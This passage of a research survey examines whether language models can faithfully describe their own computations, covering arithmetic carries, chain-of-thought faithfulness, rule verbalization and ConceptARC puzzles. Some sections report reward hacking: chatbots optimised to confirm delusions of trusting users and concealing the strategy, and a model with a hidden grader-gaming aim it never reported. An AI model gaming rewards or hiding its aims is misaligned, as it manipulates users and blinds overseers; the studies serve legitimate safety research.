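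To test whether the network used this information, Dalton needed pairs of sums that differed in a single carry. For example, 1236 + 2319 = 3555 and 1232 + 2313 = 3545 both end in 5, but only the first carries a 1 into the tens column. Transferring the carry state of the second sum to the first should change 3555 to 3545 and leave the other digits unchanged.

One method learned from 1,024 such pairs which part of the internal activity to swap. On 64 new pairs, it produced the predicted answer for only one pair (1.6%) in the first-stage model and eight pairs (12.5%) in the final-stage model, even though it swapped about half of the dimensions of the activity at the chosen point. A second method replaced all the activity in one layer at the eight tokens just before the column's calculation, and it never produced the predicted answer on another 64 pairs.

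The probes associated a direction in the network's activity with a carry, but pushing the activity in that direction didn't work either. Dalton suggests that the carry may be spread over many parts of the network, that the interventions may have been in the wrong places, or that the network may not represent a carry in the assumed form.

The models' behaviour also fits poorly with column addition. That method produces the ones digit first, so a model that used it should have no trouble writing the answer from right to left. When Dalton asked for this, accuracy fell from 82% to 23% in the first-stage model and from 86% to 57% in the final-stage model. The drop may have other causes, because the two conditions used different sums and models rarely see numbers written backwards.

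### Moving written working between models

Asking the final-stage model to show its working raised its accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%. The first-stage model gained 5 points and the second-stage model lost 2.6, but either change could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the first-stage and final-stage gains. These figures exclude sums where a model didn't finish both responses. The final-stage model often kept writing until it reached the length limit, so only 63 of its 128 six-digit sums were included.

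Training could improve either the working that a model writes or the model's use of that working. Dalton separated the two by giving all three models the working that each had written for the same 77 sums, as if the model receiving it had written it. Each model then had to give a final answer. The models' accuracy depended little on which of them received the working, but all three were more accurate with working from the final-stage model than with working from the other two.

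A second experiment, on 100 sums with two or four digits, gives exact figures for two of the models.

| Model giving the answer | No working | First-stage working | Final-stage working |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| Final-stage | 98% | 91% | 95% |

On these easier sums, both models did best when they answered straight away. When they did use written working, good working led to better results than bad working. When Dalton interrupted the working two thirds of the way through and asked for the answer, the models got only 17 to 22% of the sums right. The half-finished calculation apparently made it harder for them to answer directly.

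The strongest evidence that models rely on written working comes from ten cases in which the first-stage model's working led to a wrong answer, although both models got the sum right without it. When given this working, the first-stage model repeated the wrong answer in all ten cases and the final-stage model did so in seven. However, finished working often states the total, so the models may have copied it without using the carries.

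### Hiding a written carry

To find out which lines of the working mattered, Dalton left the text in place but prevented every later token from attending to one line, in all layers. The line's importance is the change this causes in the model's predictions:

importance = the larger of (largest average change in any one later line) and (average change in the answer)

The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model's next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they differ more. Lines that used a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", were more important in the second-stage and final-stage models than in the first-stage model. Lines that repeated the question had little importance in any of them.

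A line can score highly because hiding it changes the model's wording, even if the answer stays right. Dalton therefore also let the models continue their working with lines still hidden. Hiding the line that used a carry did only slightly more damage than hiding a random line, probably because the line before it usually states the carry too, in words such as "write 2, carry 1".

Hiding both lines reduced the final-stage model's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while hiding a random pair reduced it only to 78.6%. Some of the errors were in other digits or occurred because the model didn't finish, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the lost carry. The sample was also small, at most 51 sums. Still, interfering with written carries caused wrong answers much more reliably than interfering with internal activity caused changes to a carry.

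### Explanations before and after the answer

A model could also work out the answer while reading the question and then write working that it doesn't use to reach the answer. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested this with puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained probes to read the values of A and B at every token of the question and of the chain of thought.

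Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain of thought, the probes identified A in only 18% of cases and B in 51%. Once the model was writing, the probes identified both in at least 97% of cases, typically a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. Eight other open models showed the same pattern. When a puzzle included a variable the answer didn't require, the probes identified its value in at most 44% of cases, so the model seems to have computed mainly what it needed.

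The researchers then kept the written text fixed but replaced the model's internal activity at one equation with activity from a different puzzle. Replacing it in the chain of thought could change the final answer to that of the other puzzle, while replacing it in the question had little effect. The model depended mostly on the last relevant step. It used "B = 2 + 3" to write "B = 5", and then used "B = 5" to work out A.

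Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chains of thought are faithful, at least for such puzzles. Their problems require several steps. In an earlier study that they discuss, probes could predict the answers to sports questions before any reasoning began. Easy sums may be more like the sports questions, because if a model gets 99% of them right without writing out steps, it may not need the steps when it does write them.

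Even a faithful chain of thought describes the computation only down to a certain level of detail. "2 + 3 = 5" records which numbers the model added at that step, but not whether the network used waves, heuristics or something else to add them. Similarly, if a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1" and then uses that line, it has followed the school method of column addition, even if the carry exists only in the text and not inside the network.

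Whether "carried the 1" is a true description can therefore depend on where the model writes it. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote it after the answer, 95, so the words could not have affected that answer. If the model had written them first, researchers would still have had to change or hide them to find out whether the answer depended on them.

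## Models trained to answer in one step and then asked for the rule

When a model writes that it carried a 1, it may only be repeating one of the many explanations of addition in its training text. Researchers can avoid this problem by making up a rule, training a model on examples without stating the rule, and then asking the model to state it. No textbook contains the rule, and the researchers can check the model's answer without looking inside the network.

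In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, Emil Ryd and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on four tasks, making them answer in a single forward pass with no written working. The models already knew something about two of the tasks, sorting numbers and solving chess puzzles, but the other two were new to them.

### A hidden subtraction

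Each prompt in the first new task contains two tables. One gives a number for each of several Greek letters, and the other gives a colour for each of several numbers. The model receives a pair of letters and has to name a colour.

Suppose α is 11 and β is 3, and the second table pairs 3 with green, 8 with red, 11 with yellow and 14 with blue. The right answer for α and β is red, because 11 − 3 = 8. Adding the numbers would give blue, and using only one of them would give yellow or green. Subtraction does not appear in the instructions, so the model has to learn from the training examples to subtract the smaller number from the larger.

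Both tables change with every example. In the next prompt α might be 4, β might be 9 and 5 might be blue, so memorising that α and β go with red doesn't help. A model that keeps getting the colour right must work out the difference between the two numbers, or something equivalent, such as what to add to 3 to get 11.

This makes a wrong explanation easier to catch than it was with Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose stated method would have given the same sum as the method it actually used. In the lookup task, if a model names the right colours but claims to have added the numbers, its stated method would have produced different colours. The model can also answer well without knowing much about itself, because it only has to name the operation, not say whether its network subtracts with waves or with rules of thumb.

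### A game with an unstated rule

Ryd and colleagues also invented a game, Hot Square Capture, in which two players have one piece each on a four-by-four board. A piece moves one square horizontally or vertically, and a player wins by capturing the other piece. But a piece can capture only from a "hot" square, one whose column and row numbers add up to an even number. If White is on b2 (2 + 2 = 4) and Black is on b3 (2 + 3 = 5), only White can capture.

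The game has only 480 positions, counting every placement of the two pieces with either player to move. A model might learn good moves for many of these separately without representing the hot-square rule, in which case it would have no rule to report. This is less of a concern for the lookup task, because the researchers tested on tables unlike those used in training.

The baseline task was sorting four to eight whole numbers between 1 and 100 in increasing order, since models that couldn't explain this were unlikely to explain anything harder. For chess, the input was a position from an online puzzle and the output was the first move of the solution.

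### Better answers and invented rules

After a model answered, the researchers asked it to justify its answer. For every task except chess, they also asked it to state the rules in a separate conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had access to the correct rules, graded the replies.

Training improved accuracy on all four tasks. In Hot Square Capture, the models' statements of the rules and their reasons for their moves did not improve to match. The models made up rules, for example that the square between the two pieces must be hot, although there is no square between them when one is close enough to capture the other.

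The models' explanations of chess moves didn't keep up with their accuracy either. gpt-oss-20b's explanations became harder to follow during training, while Llama gave false reasons and referred to pieces by their squares, such as "c2", instead of as knights or queens. Ryd and colleagues conclude that models trained to answer in one pass can't give a correct reason for what they do, with sorting as a partial exception.

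Both models could usually explain sorting. In one reply that the researchers cite as a failure, the stated method was to order the numbers by their length as text and then alphabetically. This method correctly sorts any list of whole numbers. For example, 7 comes before 23 because it is shorter, and 23 comes before 41 because 2 comes before 4. The reply is muddled, though, because it also calls the result "lexicographical order", which on its own would put 100 before 23.

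The good explanations of sorting are weak evidence of self-knowledge for another reason. A model justifying its answer can see the sorted list in the conversation, and increasing order is the first rule most people would think of anyway.

In a variant of the lookup task, the model had to add the two numbers instead of subtracting them. After training, it named the right rule a substantial fraction of the time, but it had guessed addition about as often before any training, so many of its correct answers may have been guesses. If a model names the rule in 40 of 100 replies before training and 42 afterwards, only the extra 2 could reflect something it learned from the task. The replies from before training serve as a control, as did the students in Nisbett and Wilson's study who hadn't read the passages.

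### Learning the game with written reasoning

Ryd and colleagues expected that models would explain Hot Square Capture better if they learned it while writing out their reasoning. They trained both models again, this time with reinforcement learning, and let them write freely before giving a move. Both learned to play, but neither learned to state the correct rules or give correct reasons for its moves.

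Before this training, both models replied that they didn't know the rules. Llama later began to state incorrect ones. gpt-oss-20b kept writing in its reasoning that it didn't know the rules, even as its play improved, so anyone reading that reasoning would have thought it was guessing.

This is less surprising because Hot Square Capture, unlike the equation puzzles that Kudo and colleagues studied, doesn't require written steps. Both models could learn to choose a move in a single forward pass without putting the rules into words. One commenter on the experiments added that writing "I know the rules" doesn't improve a move, so the reward doesn't encourage it.

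### Objections to the experiments

Another commenter objected that the models were small and hadn't been trained to reason. Ryd replied that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, released only half a year earlier. The commenter withdrew the objection about reasoning and said the results were now more surprising. But Ryd's reply didn't address size, and there is evidence that size matters. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) taught Qwen3 models of several sizes to choose according to hidden preferences. Only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to report the preferences accurately, and it did so long after it had learned to follow them.

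The researchers themselves raised two further problems. First, their models had learned the tasks very narrowly, and a skill that works only in one format may be harder to describe. For instance, a model that could sort a list was often notably worse at inserting a new number in the right place. Second, the network may be using a method that has no neat description.

Training also made the models worse at explaining anything. The researchers mixed in ordinary instructions and answers to prevent this, and the models completely lost the ability to justify chess moves without them. Even with them, a model trained on chess for a long time tended to answer any chess question with a move. A bad explanation of a move could therefore mean that the model can't identify its reasons, or that it can no longer discuss chess. The second possibility is much less likely for the sorting task, where the models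 could still give an explanation.

The failures surprised a commenter who knew of earlier experiments in which models did describe what training had taught them. In one of these, summarised by Lindsey, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices and then asked them to describe their attitude when choosing between lotteries. The models answered "Risk-seeking". The 2025 paper *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* also describes models that worked out a concept from scattered clues in their training data and applied it elsewhere.

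The commenter's suggested explanation is that choosing the risky lottery is typical of a familiar kind of person, so a model can learn it as a character trait of the assistant it plays, and it has a word for that trait. Converting Greek letters to numbers and subtracting them isn't typical of any kind of person, so a model may learn to do this as a pattern unconnected to anything it would write about itself. If this is right, training should make a model better at reporting habits and preferences than at reporting procedures. The lookup and lottery experiments fit this prediction, but they used different models and training, so they can't show whether it is correct.

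### ArticulateRules and the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Several years earlier, *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) had found a large difference between models in a similar test. Most of the work was done by June 2023. Its dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 types of simple rule for labelling short strings of words and digits. For example, under the rule "contains the word 'lizard'", the string "pig dog 4 cat lizard" is labelled True. In one task, a model is given dozens of labelled strings and has to label another. In a second task, it is given labelled strings and has to state the rule.

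Sherburn and colleagues first checked that each model followed the rule. Ordinary examples can't show whether a model that looks for "dog" also accepts "DOG", so the researchers altered the strings in 15 ways, for instance by changing capitals, misspelling a word or moving it. If a model's stated rule differed from the intended one, they accepted it as long as it described the model's labels on a wide range of ordinary and altered strings.

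For each model, they then looked at the three types of rule it followed best:

| Model | Correct labels, altered strings | Rule stated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Curie (13 billion parameters) | 76% | 1% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 90% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 72% |

GPT-3 and GPT-4 labelled the altered strings almost equally well, but GPT-4 stated the rule ten times as often. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because GPT-4 had also been trained to follow instructions and the three types of rule could differ between models.

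Sherburn and colleagues tried to close the gap between classifying and explaining by fine-tuning GPT-3. They trained it on labelled strings until it got over 90% of labels right for ten types of rule, including on altered strings. When asked to state 200 such rules, it got none right. They then trained it on correct explanations for nine of the types and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each type. It still scored 0% on seven of the ten and exceeded 15% on only one. They acknowledge that ten types may have been too few for it to learn the general skill.

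GPT-3 did better when it only had to choose between a right and a wrong explanation. After training on such choices, it beat chance on nine of the ten types. It could often recognise a description of its behaviour that it couldn't write. However, the researchers warn that a model might choose correctly just because one option more closely resembles the examples.

Unlike the lookup experiment, ArticulateRules keeps the labelled strings in the prompt when it asks for the rule. A person can work out any of the rules from 16 examples, so GPT-4 may have done the same without drawing on any knowledge of how it labels strings. Ryd and colleagues asked for the rules in a fresh conversation with no examples, which is a harder test and a better measure of what a model has learned about its own behaviour. GPT-3's failures are striking because it couldn't state the rule even with the examples in the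 prompt.

### Later tests with larger models

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025), GPT-4 had to state a rule before applying it. The model saw sets of objects, such as a medium blue rectangle, with labels showing which of them fitted a made-up adjective. It then wrote a definition of the adjective and labelled a new set. Its labels matched its stated rule 96.3% of the time on the 34 simpler rules. But by the end of the examples, it had found a rule equivalent to the true one in only 15 of the 34 cases (44.1%). When the true rule was "circle and blue", for example, it wrote "large and blue", which fitted 85% of the examples.

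Loo and colleagues take the close match as evidence that the rule and the labels come from a common representation. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 based its labels on the rule it had just written. Late in the sequence of examples, GPT-4 also labelled fewer objects correctly when it had to give a rule (93.4%) than when it didn't (98.7%). The rules it wrote apparently left out some of what it had learned from the examples.

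Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) measured this loss directly in *Beyond Prediction*. They tested four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, giving them 100 or 200 labelled examples of objects. Each object had seven or eight attributes, and each attribute was low, medium or high. The labels followed a rule, which might require two particular attributes to be high, and the researchers made sure that only one possible rule fit the examples. The models then labelled new objects and separately stated the rule. The researchers applied the stated rule to the same new objects.

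The models' own labels were right 67 to 83% of the time. The rules they stated gave the right label only 50 to 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The rules consistently treated nearly every attribute as relevant, and no model ever named exactly the right set of attributes. So size alone doesn't solve the problem, at least up to 72 billion parameters and for rules like these. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help.

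Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to label objects and to state the rule. Correct statements of the rule rose from 0 to 97%, correct labels rose from 64 to 98%, and the model did almost as well on forms of rule it hadn't trained on. When they trained it only to state rules, it stated 96% of them correctly but labelled new objects no better than chance. A model can therefore learn to work out a rule from examples without being able to use it. Because the combined training rewarded the model for stating the true rule whether or not it used that rule to choose its labels, its success doesn't establish that the model was explaining how it chose them.

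Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to report on themselves without any examples in view. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, such as always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single add-on, a small set of extra weights, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. The add-on's success rate on behaviours it hadn't been trained on rose from 37.7% in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% in one with 14 billion. Without the add-on, every size scored below 10%.

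These results suggest that fine-tuned models can report more about their behaviour than they normally do. But most of the behaviours are habits that can be described in a sentence, and no model had to describe a calculation. In a harder case, the researchers applied the add-on to a model that had learned 52 related behaviours, all serving a hidden aim of scoring well with a flawed grader. The model reported 16 of the behaviours and never mentioned the aim.

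### Finding the rule by improving a prompt

In the comments on Ryd's experiments, one reader proposed rewarding a model for explanations that lead an untrained copy of it to the same answer. Caleb Biddulph, another commenter, pointed out that if the model knows the question, it can write "I will output red", and the copy will output red without learning anything about subtraction. He suggested using one set of instructions for every question, so that the instructions can't give away any particular answer.

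Biddulph and Carroll use this approach in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026). One model, the executor, attempts a task under written instructions. A second model, the optimiser, reads the attempts and their scores and proposes better instructions. After many rounds, the researchers keep the instructions with the highest average score on a separate set of examples. Neither model's weights change, so any new strategy has to come from the instructions. In the lookup task, good instructions would have to convey that the executor should subtract the smaller number from the larger, or it would keep choosing the wrong colours.

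Biddulph and Carroll applied the method to scoring systems with deliberate flaws. One system rewarded a chatbot for confirming the delusions of users who trusted AI and for correcting users who were sceptical. The optimised instructions described how to tell the two groups apart and what to say to each. Models that learned the same task through reinforcement learning rarely mentioned the distinction in their written reasoning. In two of the three settings, though, no prompt scored as well as reinforcement learning, so some of what training teaches may be hard to put into instructions.

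Ryd responded that this doesn't test whether a model can describe its own internal processes. The optimiser works out a strategy from attempts and scores, as a person might, so the instructions it writes are an outsider's account. This is still true if the optimiser also sees answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Its instructions may describe that model's behaviour well, but the model itself hasn't explained anything.

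Ryd agreed that it would be interesting to test whether a model that had already learned a task was better at optimising the prompt for it. If a model trained on the lookup task wrote better instructions than an untrained copy with access to the same examples, that would be evidence that the trained model could put some of what it had learned into words.

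## ConceptARC: puzzle answers compared with stated rules

A model that learns a rule through training often can't put it into words. Stating a rule should be easier when the examples are in the prompt and the model can reason in writing before it replies. Grid puzzles are a good test of this because the answer is a whole pattern of coloured squares, so a wrong answer can show which rule the model followed far better than a wrong "True" or "False" could.

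The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set of these puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only basic knowledge about objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

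Many ARC puzzles are hard even for people, and solving one doesn't show that the solver could use the same idea elsewhere. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, therefore made an easier set of puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for 480 tests in total.

### Performance and competence

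Psychologists distinguish performance, how someone does on a test, from competence, the general ability the test's designers want to measure. A solver can perform well without the competence, by finding a shortcut, or perform badly despite having it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC to look for both cases.

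The researchers tested three models that write a chain of thought before replying: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each reply had to contain a rule in words, followed by the finished grid. In the text version, the models received each grid as a table of digits, with each digit from 0 to 9 standing for a colour. In the image version, they received it as a picture. In the main comparison, they could also write and run Python code. For the human comparison, the researchers used unpublished data from the 2023 study, whose participants solved the puzzles on a screen and then described their solutions.

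The researchers sorted the rules by hand. They called a rule "correct-intended" if it captured the designers' idea, "correct-unintended" if it fitted all the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it failed on any example.

One puzzle turns a row of colours into a single square of the middle colour. Claude's rule was to find the colour numbers that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted every example and gave the right answer on the test grid, but it fails on some other rows. If the colours are in the order 1, 4, 8, both rules give 4. If the order is 4, 1, 8, the middle colour is 1, but Claude's rule still gives 4.

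### Removing the top and bottom objects

Another puzzle shows several objects in each grid, and the intended rule is to remove the highest and the lowest. With text input, each of the three models gave a different rule.

| | What to remove | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The top object and the bottom object | Intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Intended |
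| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The two smallest shapes, with ties going to the lower colour number | Unintended |
| o3 | Every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

Gemini's rule fitted all the examples but led to a wrong grid on the test. It depends on colour numbers, which the designers chose arbitrarily, so recolouring the shapes could change which ones it removes. o3's rule starts similarly but fails on at least one example.

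Beger and colleagues don't regard unintended rules as mistakes. A few examples always fit many rules, and the puzzles rely on people finding the same rule most natural. A model could find a different rule more natural and still be able to explain what it did.

A wrong rule can also give a right answer. A poster by Beger, Fu and colleagues, *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, shows o3 solving a puzzle of this kind by deleting every region that touches the edge of the grid. This rule fails on two of the examples, but o3's answer for the test grid was correct.

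### Mismatches in both directions

With text input and Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than people's 73% on their first attempt. But about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with stated rules that were incorrect or unintended, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Accuracy alone would therefore overstate how often o3 found the intended rule.

With images, the mismatch ran the other way. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. The study's breakdown of the replies also makes it possible to calculate how often a model did both:

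| | Right grid | Intended rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46.0% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57.5% | 44.2% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% | 4.0% |

When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 solved about 20 percentage points more tests than Claude, but the two stated the intended rule equally often. The claim that accuracy on text puzzles overstates competence therefore fits o3 and Gemini much better than Claude. Some of Claude's grids were marked wrong only because of their format, and accepting these would raise its score to 59.2%.

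The totals for images understate the mismatch between answers and rules, because the models often produced the right grid on some tests and stated the intended rule on others. When o3 stated the intended rule, its grid was wrong about half the time, and Gemini's was wrong four fifths of the time.

### The grids mostly followed the stated rules

Beger and colleagues also checked whether each grid matched the rule that the model gave with it, and it nearly always did. When the puzzles were presented as text, the two matched in 98.1% of o3's replies, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's. These figures include wrong grids and leave out replies that the researchers couldn't assess. The models' answers and explanations mostly agreed even when both departed from the designers' idea, so these results may not be further cases of models misdescribing their own methods.

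A match between the grid and the stated rule is weak evidence of faithfulness when the grid is right, since several rules may produce the same grid, just as carrying and estimating both produce 95. A match is better evidence when the grid is wrong. o3 got 117 of the 480 text grids wrong, and in about 61 of these its rule was unintended but fitted every example. Only about nine of all its text grids failed to match their rules, so a reader who applied o3's stated rules literally would have predicted most of those 61 wrong grids.

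The researchers conclude that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning. This is plausible for reasoning in words or code. The models were asked to write the rule before the grid, so they could follow the rule when producing the grid. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, described its addition only after writing 95. However, a match between rule and grid doesn't show how the network found the rule. A model might also work out the grid during its chain of thought and then write a rule to fit it.

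### Misread pictures

With images, the grids matched the stated rules in 93.6 to 97.4% of replies. Almost 20% of o3's replies to images combined an intended rule with a wrong grid, yet fewer than 3% counted as mismatches. The researchers probably accepted a grid as following the rule when the model had applied the rule to a misread picture.

They separately counted misreadings, such as a wrong grid size, a slightly misplaced object or a confused colour. These affected 49.1% of o3's replies, 59.7% of Claude's and 77.3% of Gemini's. A solver can see that the top and bottom objects disappear without knowing how many squares wide the grid is. But one small misreading can make the answer wrong, because a grid counts as correct only if every square is right.

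Python helped o3 solve the image puzzles much more than it helped it state their rules. With Python, o3's accuracy on the image tests rose from 5.6% to 29.2%, while the share for which it stated the intended rule rose from about 30% to 40.0%. The researchers note that models often used computer vision software to read the images, which would explain the difference.

Other visual puzzles give similar results. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) attributes about 80% of the failures it examined to perception errors. In one of its experiments, a strong model did the perception and a weaker model did the reasoning. Together they scored nearly as well as the strong model alone and far better than the weaker one alone.

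Models probably have other difficulties besides perception. On puzzles about removing stray squares, where the answer is often a large grid, o3 scored 46.7% even with text input, while people scored 89%. On counting puzzles, where the answer is often a short row, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%. The researchers take this as a sign that models have trouble producing complex grids.

People also sometimes understand a puzzle but fail to carry out the solution. Moskvichev and colleagues describe a participant who correctly copied an object into a rectangle but then deleted the original. They classed this as a "near miss" because the person had evidently understood the idea of copying.

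### How secure is the comparison with people?

The 7% figure for people depends on how one counts unclear rules. For 19% of people's correct grids, the researchers couldn't classify the rule because it was missing, unresponsive or too vague. Leaving these cases out raises the figure to 9%. If the rules in all of them had been unintended or incorrect, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as for o3. That is unlikely, but better records of people's rules could narrow the gap between people and o3 considerably.

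People also saw the puzzles as pictures, while o3's 27% figure comes from puzzles given as tables of digits. Nobody has tested whether people given digits would start sorting by them. Comparing both on images is fairer, and o3 does no better there, since 30% of its correct grids came with unintended or incorrect rules. Even this comparison isn't quite equal, because o3 could use Python to turn the pictures back into numbers.

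In a preliminary test of how much the digits matter, Beger and colleagues replaced them with symbols such as "!" and "?". GPT-5.2's accuracy on a public set of ARC puzzles was 77–81% over two runs with digits and 63–67% with symbols. They infer that the model had become too closely adapted to the usual digits and may have relied on numerical shortcuts. Unfamiliar symbols may also be harder for it to process. It still solved most of the puzzles when there were no numbers to sort.

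Classifying the rules required judgement. Four researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, and any two of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. The average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.70. This level of agreement is respectable, but it leaves the difference between o3 and Claude less certain than the difference between o3 and people.

The overall rates were stable when the researchers ran 48 tests three times, but each model's rule received the same classification in all three runs on only 54 to 56% of the tests. Gemini might well have given the intended rule for the top-and-bottom puzzle on another attempt.

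The largest gap in the human data is the lack of rules for wrong answers, because the 2023 study asked people for a rule only after they had solved a puzzle. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) offer a partial substitute in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. They started with a program that solves an ARC puzzle and had a language model suggest small changes to it. They kept a changed program only if its output exactly matched a person's wrong grid.

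This method reproduced 49.1% of the wrong answers they analysed, which came from a dataset of more than 1,700 people. Of the reproduced answers, 20.9% came from rules that fitted some of the examples and 1.7% from rules that fitted all of them. By comparison, 52.1% of o3's wrong text grids on ConceptARC came with an unintended rule that fitted every example.

However, the method favours rules close to the intended one, because every program is a small change to a correct solution. It might have missed the rule of someone who sorted shapes by an irrelevant property. LeGris and colleagues also found that people and open-weight reasoning models made similar kinds of mistakes, tending to oversimplify and to adopt rules that explained only part of what they had seen.

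### Newer models and rules written as programs

Researchers can run a rule written as a program, so they don't need human judges to check it. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) asked five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write such programs for 400 ARC puzzles. In separate conversations, it also asked the models to judge whether new pairs of grids followed the rule, make up a pair of their own, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

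When the program was correct but the model's answer to one of the other tasks was wrong, that answer agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time. The researchers present this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. It shows that such contradictions exist, but not how common they are, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program.

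A better estimate, from the published counts, is that about 8% of all answers, right or wrong, contradicted the model's own correct program. The rate was this low even though the models had to infer the rule again in each conversation. However, most of these answers were yes-or-no judgements, and the rate was about 12% when models made up their own pairs. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers designed, it was about 24% overall. Models may have been more consistent on the older puzzles partly because developers have reportedly trained some models on them.

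### ConceptARC-100

Newer open-weight models score higher on the original ConceptARC than o3 did. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.7% without using Python. But the puzzles have been public since 2023 and may have been in its training data, so the researchers generated ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts. Qwen3.5-27B was again the best model they tested, but it got only 63.5% of the grids right. The researchers reviewed the new puzzles by hand and judged them no harder than the old ones, which strengthens the suspicion that the old scores are inflated.

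Each new puzzle has ten test grids instead of three. Qwen3.5-27B solved 63.5% of all grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. If it either knew a puzzle's rule and applied it perfectly or didn't know it at all, the same overall accuracy would mean solving all ten grids in 63.5% of the puzzles. If it had the same independent chance of solving every grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. The actual result lies between these, so the model is reliable on some puzzles and erratic on many others.

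An erratic score could mean that the model's rule works only for some grids, or that the model has the right rule but sometimes misapplies it. Mondorf and colleagues scored only the answer grids, so their results don't show which explanation is correct. Collecting one stated rule per puzzle and checking it against all ten answers would help distinguish them.

The researchers recorded each model's internal activity after it had read a puzzle's three examples, then measured which puzzles had similar representations. For example, one puzzle might require recolouring the objects inside a box, another recolouring the objects above a line, and a third deleting the objects inside a box. The two recolouring puzzles should have the most similar representations if the model groups puzzles by operation, whereas the two "inside" puzzles should if it groups them by concept.

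In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles grouped more strongly by operation than by concept or by the method of choosing which objects to change. A puzzle was closer to one with the same operation than to one with a different operation in up to 73.4% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. At the layer where this figure peaked, the equivalent figures were 64.5% for concept and 57.7% for the method of choosing objects. Grouping by operation remained almost as strong when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike.

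This fits the top-and-bottom puzzle, where all the models' rules removed objects but differed in which ones. The match is only suggestive, since the models and puzzles were different. Mondorf and colleagues also haven't altered these representations to see whether the answers change, so the networks may not use the grouping to solve the puzzles.

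## Correct definitions that models fail to apply

On the grid puzzles, a model's answer usually followed the rule it had just written, even when the rule was wrong. Definitions of familiar concepts differ because a model can learn the definition of a haiku, for example, from many texts without having to write one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that define a concept correctly can also apply it.

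Their first example concerns rhyme. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then asked it to supply the missing last word of the third line in a four-line poem. The first line ended in "out", and the second and fourth in "frost" and "lost". GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no. Since "soft" sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", the model may have matched the neighbouring lines instead of the first one.

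The researchers call this combination of answers "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". They named the failure after the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have put up to impress Catherine the Great.

### Why exams work for people

An exam contains only a few of the questions an examiner could ask. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that it can still test understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one good question can expose the mistake. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that only a person who understands the concept will get entirely right.

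Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the syllable pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku. Both groups would wrongly accept a 5-8-5 poem, so asking about that poem would identify everyone who has misunderstood. But a model might reject the 5-8-5 poem and still accept a 6-7-5 poem, a combination of answers that no person in this example would give. It would then pass the one-question test without understanding haikus.

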